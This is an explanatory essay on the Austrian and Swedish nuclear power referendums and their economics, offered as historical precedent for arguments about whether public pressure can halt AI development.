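# Nuclear power referendums and phase-outs as precedents for stopping AI

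## The claim that AI is too valuable to stop, and what nuclear power promised in the 1970s

From 1978 on, Austria, Sweden, Italy and Germany each decided to give up nuclear power. Austrian voters refused in 1978 to let a finished reactor start. Swedish voters backed a plan in 1980 to keep their reactors for the time being and close them in the distant future. Italy shut its nuclear stations after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident. Germany's parliament legislated a phase-out, the closure of working reactors over a set period, "without a plebiscite" (Kirchhof 2020, *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*).

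These decisions now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. People who want to halt AI, or some part of it, often hear that it is worth too much money for public pressure to stop it. This is the commercial-value claim, which can be made about any lucrative technology. The reasoning is that the firms and investors who expect to earn from the technology can outspend its opponents, officials want the jobs and tax revenue, and a country that abstains may lose the business to a neighbour. On this view, movement pressure, the influence that organised citizens have on a decision through protest, campaigning, lawsuits or votes, might slow a project or push it elsewhere, but somebody will eventually build it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, but it also relies on rivalry with authoritarian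 states, which is a separate reason and needs separate evidence.

One clear exception is enough to refute a claim that broad, and people usually name nuclear power. The research group AI Impacts has collected cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen mostly on others. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) counts nuclear power as such a case for some countries but clearly not for others. France makes about 70% of its electricity in reactors, while neighbouring Italy makes none. The two countries could have bought much the same reactors, so engineering alone does not explain the difference. AI Impacts concludes that political decisions can determine whether a country uses a technology.

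For the example to work, nuclear power must also have been valuable, or the people who gave it up must at least have thought it was. Public opposition must also have been decisive, rather than, say, construction costs that were rising anyway. The value of nuclear power is easier to check than the role of public opposition, and it depends heavily on the stage of a power station's life at which it is assessed.

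### How a nuclear power station earns its money

A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear economics* puts the share of lifetime cost that falls before a station starts operating at as much as 70%. Fuel is a small item: over its life a reactor's fuel costs about a third to a half as much as a coal plant's, and between a fifth and a quarter as much as a modern gas plant's, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power*. (The association is the industry's own trade body, but nobody much disputes this part.)

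Economists compare power stations by their levelised cost, the price per unit of electricity at which a station just breaks even over its life:

levelised cost = Σ [(Bₜ + Oₜ + Fₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ Σ [Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ]

Here B, O and F are the spending on building, operation and fuel in year t, E is the electricity the station sells that year, and r is the discount rate, roughly the return that lenders and owners require. With a reactor, nearly all of B comes in the first years and all of E comes later, so a high r makes its electricity more expensive. A reactor typically takes over five years to build, against about two for a gas plant, and it earns nothing in that time while interest accumulates on the loans. The World Nuclear Association reproduces OECD estimates for new American plants in which raising the discount rate from 3% to 10% increases the cost of nuclear electricity from about $44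 to $99 per megawatt-hour, and that of electricity from gas from $41 to $49.

The lopsided costs also mean that the value a ban destroys depends heavily on its date. In an invented example that ignores interest, a station costs 100 over its life, 70 of it before start-up, and sells electricity worth 110. A ban before construction starts destroys a profit of 10. A ban on the day construction ends destroys 80, because the 70 already spent is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover, and only 30 of further spending is needed to earn 110 in sales. Closing the station halfway through its working life, with 55 of sales and 15 of costs still to come, destroys 40.

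The economic value of a nuclear reactor depends heavily on whether it has already been built. AI Impacts cites estimates by the investment bank Lazard that put electricity from a new American reactor at $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, compared with $44 to $73 from a new gas plant and $29 from an existing reactor. At those prices, a utility has no financial reason to build a reactor, but it gives up some of the cheapest power available if it shuts a working one. Anyone who cites nuclear power as a valuable technology that the public turned down therefore has to specify which reactors and what period they mean.

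The loss to the country from giving up a reactor, as distinct from the loss to its owner, depends on whether there is a substitute. A substitute is another way to get roughly the same benefit at a bearable price, such as gas or imported power. If there is one, the country loses the difference between what it costs and what the reactor would cost to run. Otherwise, factories may have to cut production.

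Who owns the asset also matters. The World Nuclear Association says that governments or regulated utilities built every nuclear plant now operating, under rules that made it virtually certain they would recover their costs. The International Energy Agency's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025) also finds that governments provide most of the financing, through utilities they own, and gives a typical payback period of 20 to 30 years for a conventional project. Kirchhof writes that in the early decades many private suppliers backed nuclear energy only once states had taken on the financial risk.

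Value capture, the share of a technology's benefit that its owner can keep as income, was modest for nuclear power because a utility with regulated prices passes much of any saving on to its customers. It also passes on much of any loss, so cancelled reactors hurt taxpayers and electricity users more than shareholders. In many countries, the government that had to decide whether to stop a reactor also owned it, directly or through a company it controlled. This gave the government a strong reason to continue, but it also let voters influence the owner through elections, which they cannot do with a private firm.

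### What forecasters expected after the first oil shock

The price of crude oil quadrupled between December 1973 and February 1974, which made the case for reactors look overwhelming to countries that burned oil to make electricity. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, compared fuel costs in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Even if the price of uranium ore tripled and the price of enrichment doubled, nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for fuel oil. For a station running at 65% of its full output over the year, the saving would be about $70 a year per kilowatt of capacity, or some $70 million a year for one large reactor. That would repay the extra cost of building a nuclear station instead of an oil-fired one within three to four years.

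Goodman and Krymm reasoned that, on economics alone, every new station meant to run around the clock on a large grid should be nuclear from 1980 onwards, except in countries with plenty of untapped coal or hydropower. They forecast somewhat less than that because they allowed for the difficulty of borrowing huge sums while inflation and interest rates were at their peak, and for safety concerns whose effect on public acceptance remained "to be judged". Their reference case still had world nuclear capacity rising from about 92 gigawatts in 1975 to 3,600 in 2000, when they thought nuclear stations would generate more than half of the world's electricity. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.)

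At the end of 2000, the world had 438 reactors with 351 gigawatts of capacity, by the IAEA's count, and they supplied about 16% of its electricity. The reference case was too high by a factor of ten. Capacity has grown little since. Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* gives 377 gigawatts for the end of 2024.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which at the time both promoted and regulated the American industry, was also too optimistic. Goodman and Krymm printed its forecast alongside their own, and the Commission's lowest figure for 2000 was about seven times too high. Utilities had also placed real orders. At the end of March 1974 the Commission counted 44 American reactors with operating licences, 54 under construction and 109 on order, nearly 198 gigawatts in all (U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). Over half of that capacity was only on order, however, and a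 utility can still cancel cheaply at that stage.

Forecasts fell quickly. According to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, a 1975 update cut the Commission's low forecast for American nuclear capacity in 2000 from 850 gigawatts to 625. By 1980 the IAEA's highest forecast for the whole world was less than half of what Goodman and Krymm had thought likely five years earlier.

| World nuclear capacity in 2000 | Gigawatts |
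|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission forecast, 1974 | 2,450 to 3,950 |
| Goodman and Krymm, 1975, reference case | 3,600 |
| Goodman and Krymm, 1975, maximum case | 5,300 |
| IAEA estimate, 1980 | 1,030 to 1,650 |
| Actual capacity at the end of 2000 | 351 |

Much of the demand that would have justified the missing 3,000 gigawatts never appeared, so protesters should not be credited with the shortfall. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences has pointed out that a set of models from the early 1970s drastically overestimated how much energy of any kind the United States would use in 2000, because they extrapolated from years of cheap oil and missed the later price shocks and the efficiency measures that followed. Nuclear forecasts had also begun to fall before the oil shock. In Goodman and Krymm's table, American forecasts for 1980 peaked at 151 gigawatts in 1971, then fell to 132 in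 1972 and 102 by 1974.

The forecasts are better evidence of what people believed. That matters because the claim that AI is too valuable to stop is about incentives, which depend on what people expect to earn. In 1975, a minister or a union leader could read in official publications that reactors would soon power half the world. Judged by such expectations, nuclear power looked enormously valuable when the Austrian and Swedish disputes began, and much less valuable by the time Italy voted.

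In Sweden, most of the industrial establishment expected to gain from nuclear power. Lönnroth (2006), in *Tjernobyl plus 20*, lists the state, private industry and the large cities among the programme's backers. The engineering firm ASEA had formed a joint venture with the state, ASEA-Atom, to design reactors and make fuel. The State Power Board and several cities produced electricity, and so did steel and paper companies, which also needed a great deal of it. The Wallenberg group of companies controlled ASEA, as well as an electric utility and a large share of the industry that used the power, so it stood to gain as both seller and buyer. The governing Social Democrats and much of Swedish industry also hoped that reactors would become an excellent export, but according to Lönnroth, that market never developed.

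Austria had a similar coalition behind nuclear power. The House of Austrian History's *1969–1978* describes an energy plan with three nuclear stations, the first at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The plant website's *before the referendum* lists the Social Democratic government, the trade union, industry and the chamber of commerce as supporters of the 732-megawatt reactor. Labour and business together are about as strong a domestic lobby as a technology can have.

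### Four ways of stopping, and three kinds of referendum

"Stopping" nuclear power can mean any of four things. The first is preventing a finished station from ever running, as Austria did at Zwentendorf. This is the most expensive point at which to stop a single reactor, because the owner has already paid to build it and will never sell any electricity from it.

A ban on new plants is far cheaper because it gives up only projects that nobody has paid for yet. Austria also took this step. Zwentendorf's *after the referendum* dates the law prohibiting nuclear energy to December 1978, and the law ruled out the other stations in the energy plan as well as the finished one. A moratorium is weaker, since it halts new building or use for a limited or open-ended period but lets whatever is already running continue.

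Closing working plants means giving up years of cheap electricity and replacing it immediately, because homes and factories are already using it. Italy and Germany both did this.

The remaining possibility is delay, which can apply to any of the other three and help either side. Delaying construction by a year adds a year's interest to the cost and may end the project. The owner of a reactor makes money when its closure is delayed, because the station keeps selling electricity and may already have paid for itself.

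Sweden's 1980 referendum covered both working reactors and reactors that had not yet sold any electricity. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* counted twelve in all, of which six were running, four were ready to start and two were unfinished. The proposal to abandon nuclear power would have ended all twelve within ten years. A Swede who voted for it was voting to close some reactors and give up others, and the sums at stake were different for each group. The plan that prevailed postponed closure and let all twelve run in the meantime.

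The legal force of a vote matters as much as its wording. A binding referendum, such as Austria's in 1978, has legal effect by itself. A consultative referendum, such as Sweden's, advises parliament, which may interpret the result or ignore it. Time nevertheless described the Swedish government as "now obliged" to act on the result, and in practice a government suffers politically if it asks the public a question and disregards the answer. Italy uses the abrogative referendum, which is binding but can only strike out all or part of an existing law. Italian voters therefore cannot order the government to shut a power station. They can delete the clauses that support nuclear construction, and the politicians then decide what to do about the reactors.

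German opponents of nuclear power could not bring the issue to a national referendum, because the constitution provides for federal referendums only on adopting a new constitution or redrawing state borders. They had to work through demonstrations, the courts and elections.

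## Austria from 1972 to 1986 and the reactor that never ran

Austrian politicians wanted nuclear power before the country's electricity companies did. According to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, the companies hesitated in the programme's early years because Austria had no uranium and could still build cheap hydroelectric stations. Politicians considered the whole economy, and expected reactors to bring Austria into a growing industry and hold down electricity prices. The two parties that dominated post-war Austria, the Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party, agreed on this, and hardly anyone objected.

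The company that built the Zwentendorf station was founded in February 1970. According to *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf* (Martinovsky, 2012), Verbund, the national electricity company, held half of it, and the utilities of seven of the nine provinces held the rest. When the Social Democrats came to power that year, they gained control of Verbund's half. They also governed the province of Carinthia, whose stake gave them a majority. The government was therefore the reactor's main owner, as in many other countries.

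Early in 1971, after seeing new cost figures, Verbund itself asked to postpone construction by two years and build a hydroelectric station at Altenwörth on the Danube first. It expected the station to produce cheaper electricity with a much smaller risk of breakdowns. Industry and the provincial utilities protested, a Lower Austrian politician warned of a power crisis, and on 22 March 1971 the shareholders voted to go ahead with the reactor. The reactor was therefore not clearly a good deal even before the money was spent, though the oil crisis two years later made it look better.

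Ground was broken on 4 April 1972. Over the next six years the health ministry issued 53 partial permits with more than 1,000 conditions, and by June 1978 the plant was complete and had all the authorisations it needed to start, as even the anti-nuclear group PLAGE says. The 732-megawatt reactor would have generated about 4.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly a tenth of Austria's electricity at the time, if it ran at 65% of full output, the figure Goodman and Krymm assumed in their forecasts.

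In the same month the company's managers told a parliamentary committee that the plant, including its fuel, would have tied up about 8.5 billion schillings by the end of 1978. They said that keeping it ready while it stood idle would cost another 32 to 55 million schillings a month.

### How the opposition grew

In the early 1970s, more than half of people living around Zwentendorf approved of the plant and over 30% were indifferent, according to research that Bayer cites. About 200 people joined a protest drive to the site in 1970. In 1972, the activist Walther Soyka came to a planning hearing with powers of attorney from some 900 objectors, and the police removed him from the room.

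Larger protests started elsewhere. In Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, people campaigned against a reactor that Switzerland wanted to build at Rüthi, a few kilometres from the border. The main regional newspaper supported them, and one demonstration drew about 20,000 people. In Upper Austria, citizens' groups fought the country's planned second station, at St. Pantaleon, until the government postponed and then dropped it. Most of these early opponents were conservatives, and many belonged to nature protection groups.

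Left-wing groups joined the anti-nuclear movement in larger numbers from 1975, after demonstrators occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany. Local committees formed in nearly all the larger Austrian provincial capitals and set up a national umbrella organisation, the Initiative of Austrian Nuclear Power Opponents. It demanded that Zwentendorf never start, that Austria build no other reactors and store no nuclear waste, and that neighbouring countries keep their reactors away from the border.

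From October 1976 the government held public debates in the provincial capitals, with scientists on both sides, because it believed that people who knew more would worry less. It had hoped to attract undecided citizens, but organised opponents filled the halls. In Linz they occupied the platform and the meeting broke up. In Vienna the audience voted the chairman out and turned the evening into a discussion of how to stop Zwentendorf. The sociologist Helga Nowotny, who studied the campaign for its official record, thought it failed in large part because the plant was almost complete and people assumed that the decision had already been made.

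Between May 1975 and the end of the debates, the share of Austrians who thought nuclear stations more dangerous than other power stations rose from 55% to 64%. Martinovsky takes these poll figures from Alexander Tollmann, a geologist who later led one of the two main campaigns for a no vote. Other events in those two years may also have contributed to the rise. According to the Österreichische Mediathek, the national sound and video archive, radio reports in 1976 included warnings about what would happen to the power supply without the plant. A year later, they covered an increasingly heated dispute, especially over nuclear waste.

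According to estimates in Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998), the movement had about 500,000 people at its height, in a country with some five million voters. Its street protests were far smaller. By Tollmann's count, about 8,000 people travelled to Zwentendorf for the big demonstration of June 1977. The operators had to fly the fuel in by helicopter in January 1978, after activists discovered a plan to deliver it in secret.

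### Why Kreisky asked the voters

Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, did not need a referendum, because his party had a majority in parliament and the plant already had all its permits. But he did not want his party to be solely responsible for the reactor, since the People's Party had governed when the project began and one of its provincial governors had secured the site. The government at first required all three parliamentary parties to agree before the plant could start. Later it asked only for the People's Party's consent.

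That party was split between its industrial wing, which wanted the reactor, and others who had begun to doubt it. In the summer of 1978 the party's chairman, Josef Taus, broke off talks with Kreisky and found a position that both camps could accept, which was that the party supported nuclear power in principle but safety came first, and the safety questions were still open. Bayer thinks the party hoped to repeat what had happened in Sweden in 1976, when the opposition made nuclear power a central election issue and won. hdgö's *1974–1978*, a page by the House of Austrian History, says the People's Party became anti-nuclear "overnight", which is a little too strong, because although Taus clearly backed a no vote, the party told its supporters to follow their consciences.

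Martinovsky quotes the memoirs of Heinz Fischer, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, on how Kreisky chose a referendum. In hospital after an operation, Kreisky told visitors that it would be equally wrong to waste billions of schillings and to force the project through, which would release the People's Party from its responsibility. He was sure voters would say yes, and the opposition would then have to accept the result. Polls at the time showed about 60% in favour. Kreisky had previously refused to hold a referendum, although anti-nuclear activists had proposed one and the industrialists' association had also taken up the idea.

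Fischer pointed out that Austrians can vote only on a bill that parliament has passed, and no bill was needed to start the plant. Kreisky told him to invent one. The resulting bill made the start-up of any nuclear station subject to permission by federal law, and its next paragraph gave Zwentendorf that permission. Parliament passed it on 28 June 1978 and again on 7 July, after the upper house had objected. Mehr Demokratie, a German association for direct democracy, prints the ballot question in full. It asked whether this bill on the peaceful use of nuclear energy should become law, and named Zwentendorf only in brackets. A voter who liked nuclear power but distrusted this site, which was near Vienna and in an area with a history of earthquakes, could not vote on the two issues separately.

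The yes campaign had far more money. The Social Democrats, the trade unions and the electricity industry paid for it, and the industry distributed a 24-page brochure and ran many newspaper advertisements. Tollmann's group relied mainly on gifts from about 2,000 people, mostly between five and a few hundred schillings each. Tollmann had an incentive to stress the imbalance, and the opponents got some public help, including 500,000 schillings from the Vorarlberg government for one organisation. Even so, if the commercial-value claim is right, the technology's backers should win in this situation.

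In the last two weeks before the vote, journalists asked Kreisky about a possible defeat, and he replied, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign." According to the House of Austrian History, members of the People's Party then became especially active against the plant. Kreisky defended the remark in his memoirs. He wrote that the latest polls had alarmed him because they showed that his own supporters were not planning to turn out, and that he would have lost by much more without the threat.

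### The result of 5 November 1978

Martinovsky gives the Interior Ministry's final count as 1,606,777 votes against the bill and 1,576,709 in favour, or 50.47% against, on a turnout of 64.1%. Many later accounts use the slightly different figures that the interior minister read out on the night, which put the gap at 29,469 votes. Those figures appear in *the year 1978* on the plant's website.

No won by 30,068 votes in the final count. If 15,035 people, about one voter in 212, had switched from no to yes, yes would have won. Nearly 76,000 people spoiled their ballots, more than twice the margin, and 1.8 million did not vote.

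| Province | Stake in the plant | Turnout | Voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 1.67% | 75.8% | 84.4% |
| Tyrol | 13.34% | 44.5% | 65.8% |
| Salzburg | 2.5% | 61.0% | 56.7% |
| Upper Austria | 8.33% | 68.0% | 52.8% |
| Lower Austria | 10.83% | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Styria | 10% | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| Carinthia | 3.33% | 63.0% | 45.9% |
| Vienna | none | 63.7% | 44.6% |
| Burgenland | none | 68.0% | 40.2% |

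Part-ownership of the plant did not persuade people to support it. Tyrol had the largest stake of any provincial utility, and Tyroleans voted against the plant by almost two to one. Support was highest in the two provinces with no stake. In Zwentendorf itself, which had benefited economically from the construction work, 55.6% voted yes.

It is unclear how many of the no votes were votes against Kreisky rather than the plant. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, concludes that the campaign turned indirectly into a contest between government and opposition, with the unions and employers' associations on the government's side. The vote within Vienna fits this conclusion, since working-class districts that voted Social Democratic supported the plant and middle-class districts rejected it.

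A voter study from July 1979 tried to measure the effect. About 13% of Social Democratic supporters had gone against their party and voted no, while only about 9% of People's Party supporters favoured the plant. The researchers thought the result would have been much the same without the party battle, because its effects cancelled out. Some People's Party supporters who liked nuclear power voted no out of loyalty, and many Social Democrats who disliked it stayed at home rather than vote against Kreisky. The finding was convenient for the Social Democrats, whose central secretary supported nuclear power and chaired the society that published it. The margin was only one percentage point, so a result that was "much the same" could still have gone the other way.

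Bayer puts more weight on the parties. Turnout was low in many places where the People's Party was dominant, and Bayer infers that the party's pro-nuclear supporters did not bother to vote because it had not told them how to. If so, Taus did more to defeat the reactor by withholding a recommendation than by opposing it.

Party loyalty explains very little in Vorarlberg, however. The Social Democrats had won 35.6% there in the 1975 general election, but only 15.6% of the province's voters backed the plant, and the party's provincial branch had come out against it in 1977. Vorarlberg had been arguing about reactors since the Rüthi campaign, long before Kreisky's future became an issue. Based on the turnout figures, the province cast roughly 85,000 more no votes than yes votes, nearly three times the national margin. Without Vorarlberg's votes, the plant would have started. The same is true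 of Tyrol's because the vote was so close, so no single group can claim the victory, but Vorarlberg is the best evidence that years of local campaigning changed the result.

The next general election, in May 1979, also suggests that many people judged the reactor and the chancellor separately. The Social Democrats won 51% of the vote, their best result ever, six months after losing the referendum. By then, though, the government had dropped the issue. *The Austrian nuclear power referendum* (Gehmacher and Plasser, 1980), a paper for the polling company GfK, uses survey data to study how the nuclear issue affected the election.

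### The law of December 1978

Kreisky offered to resign, but his party refused, and he stayed on with wider powers. According to Fischer, he had decided on the night of the count that a very narrow no was better than a very narrow yes, which would have caused his party trouble until the election.

Kreisky still had a legal problem. The referendum was binding, but it bound parliament only on the bill on the ballot. That bill would have both required permission to run the plant and granted that permission. When voters rejected it, neither part became law, so the company kept its existing permits and faced no new legal barrier. He and his colleagues worried that the company might go to court and win the right to run the plant.

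On 15 December 1978, parliament unanimously passed a law of a few lines that banned building nuclear power stations in Austria or starting any that already existed. The two large parties had spent the preceding weeks blaming each other for the fiasco, and Bayer suspects that the parties agreed so readily because none expected to gain from the issue in the coming election. The ban was an ordinary law, so parliament could repeal it. Both large parties said they would do so only after another referendum, and the Social Democrats added that two-thirds of parliament should have to approve holding one.

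### Seven years of keeping the plant ready

The owners mothballed the reactor and waited. On the day the ban passed, a union leader had mentioned in parliament that there could be a second referendum. In 1980 a union-led petition to start the plant did comparatively well, while a rival petition against nuclear power from the People's Party side fell short of expectations. Bayer also cites surveys from the early 1980s that show opinion moving clearly in favour of nuclear power. The movement that had won in 1978 had largely dissolved, because only the referendum had held its conservatives and communists together.

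Fred Sinowatz, who succeeded Kreisky as chancellor in 1983, made the most serious attempt to overturn the ban. He called for a "national consensus" and proposed a free vote, so that members of parliament could change their minds without embarrassing their parties. In the debate on 21 March 1985, a Social Democrat from the electricity industry argued that more than 350 reactors were running around the world and nothing catastrophic had happened. The motion for a new referendum received 91 votes to 90, about 30 short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

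Almost everyone had voted with their party after all. The People's Party opposed the motion as a bloc, although its business wing still wanted the plant. Bayer thinks its leaders feared that an agreement would look like a Social Democratic victory, whereas a failure would make both parties look equally bad. The same month, the shareholders agreed to wind up the company quietly, and it began selling the fuel rods and other parts.

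The accident at Chernobyl came thirteen months later, too late to have stopped Zwentendorf, but it ended the argument about whether Austria should ever try again. Within days, in May 1986, the mayor of Vienna, both main candidates for president and Sinowatz himself declared the project finished for good. The political scientist Wolfgang C. Müller has suggested that without the accident Austria might have returned to nuclear power at the end of the 1980s.

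### Who made Austria anti-nuclear

Bayer argues that political parties and interest groups built Austria's anti-nuclear consensus from above, after Chernobyl. Austrians now tend to remember 1978 as the moment the nation turned against nuclear power, which Bayer considers largely a myth. The years from 1979 to 1985 are hard to explain otherwise, because opinion soon swung back and the Social Democrats spent two years looking for a way to put the question to voters again. Neither would be likely if the referendum had expressed a settled national conviction.

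The thesis is weaker on why the plant stayed shut in the meantime. Bayer's evidence for this period comes from the parliamentary minutes of every debate on nuclear power between the referendum and Chernobyl, which naturally make the parties seem to be in charge. And the rules that defeated Sinowatz came out of the referendum. Before 1978 a simple majority could have started the reactor, and the Social Democrats had one. Afterwards no party was willing to act without a second popular vote, so the People's Party could block the plant just by declining to cooperate. Bayer is right that the protesters of the 1970s had no influence on the vote of March 1985, but that vote had to take place because of them.

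The movement also outlived the umbrella organisation. Forum Politische Bildung credits the movement with giving rise to other protest movements in the 1980s, and in November 1986 a Green party entered parliament with 4.8% of the vote. Bayer is probably right that the unanimity of 1986 came from the top. Pressure from the movement had its effect earlier, by turning a routine start-up into a political question when the two large parties were ready to fight over it.

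### What Austria paid, and what it used instead

By the time the owners gave up, Zwentendorf had cost 14 billion schillings (about €1.02 billion) including maintenance and winding-up, or around €200 for every person entitled to vote in 1978. About 8.5 billion schillings was already committed when the voters decided. Keeping the plant ready for the 76 months until March 1985 would account for another 2.4 to 4.2 billion, at the managers' estimate of 32 to 55 million a month. Austria therefore spent a good part of the total in the hope of reversing the decision.

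According to PLAGE, the strongest argument on the yes side was the money already spent. That money was a sunk cost, so it was not in itself a reason to vote yes. But the voters gave up the chance to run a finished reactor for little more than the price of its fuel and staff. At Goodman and Krymm's 1975 prices, a plant of this size would have saved about $50 million a year in fuel compared with an oil-fired station. The saving would have been much smaller compared with hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel.

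Supporters of the plant had warned that without it Austria would have blackouts, or that electricity would have to become three or four times as expensive to hold demand down. The blackouts did not happen. As substitutes, the utilities built a coal-fired station at Dürnrohr, close to the idle reactor, and more hydroelectric stations on the Danube. These projects also met opposition, and in 1984 protesters turned against a planned dam at Hainburg, downstream from Vienna.

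## Sweden from 1973 to 2005 and the vote that allowed twelve reactors

Swedish politicians agreed about nuclear power for some 25 years. Parliament funded atomic research from 1946 and usually approved the annual sums without debate. Johansson and Westerståhl (1998), whose history *Kärnkraftsavvecklingen* treats the later phase-out as a political failure, date the end of this period to 1972, when the first commercial reactor started at Oskarshamn. The power companies were then planning for 14 reactors by 1980.

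They had six by that date. *The Economic Impact of Nuclear Power Discontinuation in Sweden* (Bergman, 1980) attributes the delay partly to strong opposition and partly to lower expected demand. In 1972 the industry expected Sweden to need 178 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but by 1980 the forecast for that year had fallen to 105 billion. The expansion that opponents were fighting therefore already looked too large.

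### How the Centre Party won an election and lost the argument

The Centre Party, which had its roots among farmers, was the first party to turn against nuclear power. In 1973 Birgitta Hambraeus, one of its members of parliament, challenged the expansion programme. The industry minister replied that Sweden had dammed most of the rivers it could, so it had to choose between oil and uranium. Hambraeus had got much of her information from Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate in physics who had worked on Sweden's early reactors and later opposed the technology. Alfvén also convinced the party's leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin.

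By the middle of 1974 opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters in the polls, and in 1976 they led by 50% to 25%. Johansson and Westerståhl think opposition grew partly because other parties stayed quiet. The conservative Moderates and the Liberals favoured reactors but said little about them, because they hoped to govern with the Centre Party after the 1976 election. That left the governing Social Democrats, under Olof Palme, to defend the programme almost alone.

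Fälldin promised that no new reactor would start and that Sweden would give up nuclear power by 1985, according to *Opposition to nuclear power*, an account of the dispute by the state power company Vattenfall. The three parties won and formed the first centre-right government in 44 years. Holmberg (2021), in *Kärnkraft*, writes that nuclear power contributed to Palme's defeat.

Fälldin's coalition partners then would not let him keep the promise. A second reactor started at Barsebäck, near Malmö, in 1977, while he was prime minister. (The date comes from *General data in accordance with the requirements in Article 37* (2019), a report by SSM, the Swedish nuclear regulator.) The coalition collapsed over the issue in October 1978, and the Liberals formed a minority government. By then, pressure from the movement had helped to change the government but had not closed any reactors.

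### Three Mile Island and the decision to ask the voters

In early 1979 the dispute seemed to be ending. Supporters of nuclear power had caught up in the polls by March 1978 and were a majority by the end of the year. The Liberal government had prepared a bill to finish twelve reactors, run them for their full lifetimes and build no more. Palme expected a broad majority for it.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, suffered a partial meltdown. One week later the Social Democratic leadership decided to reconsider its policy and accept a referendum. Opponents of nuclear power had been asking for one since 1974. In a motion to Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, the Left Party Communists complained that parliament had rejected the idea every time. Once Palme agreed, the other parties followed.

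Palme explained the decision to hold a referendum in a speech that his party published as a campaign pamphlet, *Energi för en säker och trygg framtid* (Palme, 1980). Party congresses in 1975 and 1978 had promised to reconsider nuclear power if anything changed their view of its risks, and no proper inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident could finish before the general election in September. Johansson and Westerståhl see a more tactical motive. The issue had already helped to lose the party one election, and it divided the party because many of its women and young voters had turned against reactors. A referendum kept the subject out of the 1979 campaign. The two explanations are compatible, and the second closely resembles Kreisky's reason for holding a referendum in Austria.

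The accident briefly restored a clear majority to opponents of nuclear power in Sweden, but support was growing again within a couple of months, as it became clear that nobody could show serious harm from the radiation. By then the parties had committed themselves. Fälldin returned to office after the September election and gave energy policy to a minister without a party until the vote, as he told parliament in *Regeringsförklaringen 12 oktober 1979* (Fälldin 1979).

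### Three options, all of them called phase-outs

The referendum was consultative, but Bergman notes that every party in parliament promised to respect the result. Swedish voters chose among three answers, while the question Kreisky lost on had offered two. SCB, the national statistics office, prints the text of all three in its official record, *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980).

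Under Option 1, Sweden would phase out nuclear power at whatever rate was possible given the electricity needed "to maintain employment and prosperity". To reduce dependence on oil until renewable energy became available, the country would use at most the twelve reactors that were then running, finished or under construction, with no further nuclear expansion. Safety would determine the order in which reactors closed.

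Option 2 had exactly the same text on the front, but its ballot paper also had a back. This promised:

- vigorous energy saving, protection for the weakest groups in society, and limits on electricity use, including measures to prevent direct electric heating in new permanent buildings;
- faster research on renewable energy under public leadership;
- safety and environmental improvements at the nuclear stations, a special safety study of each reactor, and a safety committee with local members at each station;
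- no electricity from oil- and coal-fired condensing plants if it could be avoided;
- public responsibility for most electricity production and distribution, with state and municipal ownership of nuclear stations and other important new power plants, and a tax to take away excess profits from hydropower.

Under Option 3, Sweden would not expand nuclear power further. It would close the six working reactors within ten years, never start the ones that had not yet received fuel, and replace the energy through savings and renewables. Until then, the six would have to meet stricter safety rules, and would close at once if safety studies required it. Sweden would also ban uranium mining, the reprocessing of spent fuel and the export of reactors, and work harder against nuclear weapons. The proposal promised extra jobs from alternative energy, efficiency and the processing of raw materials.

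| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors to be used | At most 12 | At most 12 | The 6 already running |
| Time limit | None | None | 10 years |
| Public ownership | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Parties in favour | Moderates | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre, Left Party Communists, Christian Democrats |
| Votes | 904,968 | 1,869,344 | 1,846,911 |
| Share | 18.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |

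Johansson and Westerståhl say that options 1 and 2 were separate only because the Social Democrats did not want to campaign alongside the Moderates. The ownership clause was a convenient way to keep the Moderates out, and it gave private owners of power stations a reason to prefer option 1. But the Social Democrats also needed Moderate votes to beat option 3, so options 1 and 2 shared a front page. A labour-movement committee campaigned for option 2, and the People's Campaign against Nuclear Power, an alliance of anti-nuclear groups, campaigned for option 3.

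Palme's pamphlet argued that closing the reactors quickly would threaten jobs and leave Sweden dependent on coal, and that the country could not afford to waste the money it had already spent on them. The Austrian government had made the same sunk-cost argument and lost, but the argument was stronger in Sweden, where six reactors were already producing a quarter of the electricity.

Although the ballot had three options, 86% of voters in surveys from the time described themselves as broadly for or against nuclear power, and a majority disliked the splitting of the pro-reactor side in two. By 51% to 40%, voters would have preferred the government and parliament to decide without a referendum, and only supporters of option 3 disagreed.

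### One vote with two majorities

About 4.78 million people voted on 23 March 1980, a turnout of 75.6%, and 3.3% cast blank ballots. Options 1 and 2 together took 58%. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum for the US Treasury, described this as a wide majority for going from six reactors to twelve. It also reported that the result had raised confidence in Swedish industry and ended the moratorium on two finished reactors.

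The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* suggested that the size of the vote for the strictest option might be the real news. All three options promised to phase out nuclear power, so every valid, non-blank vote, about 97% of the total, was nominally a vote to give it up eventually.

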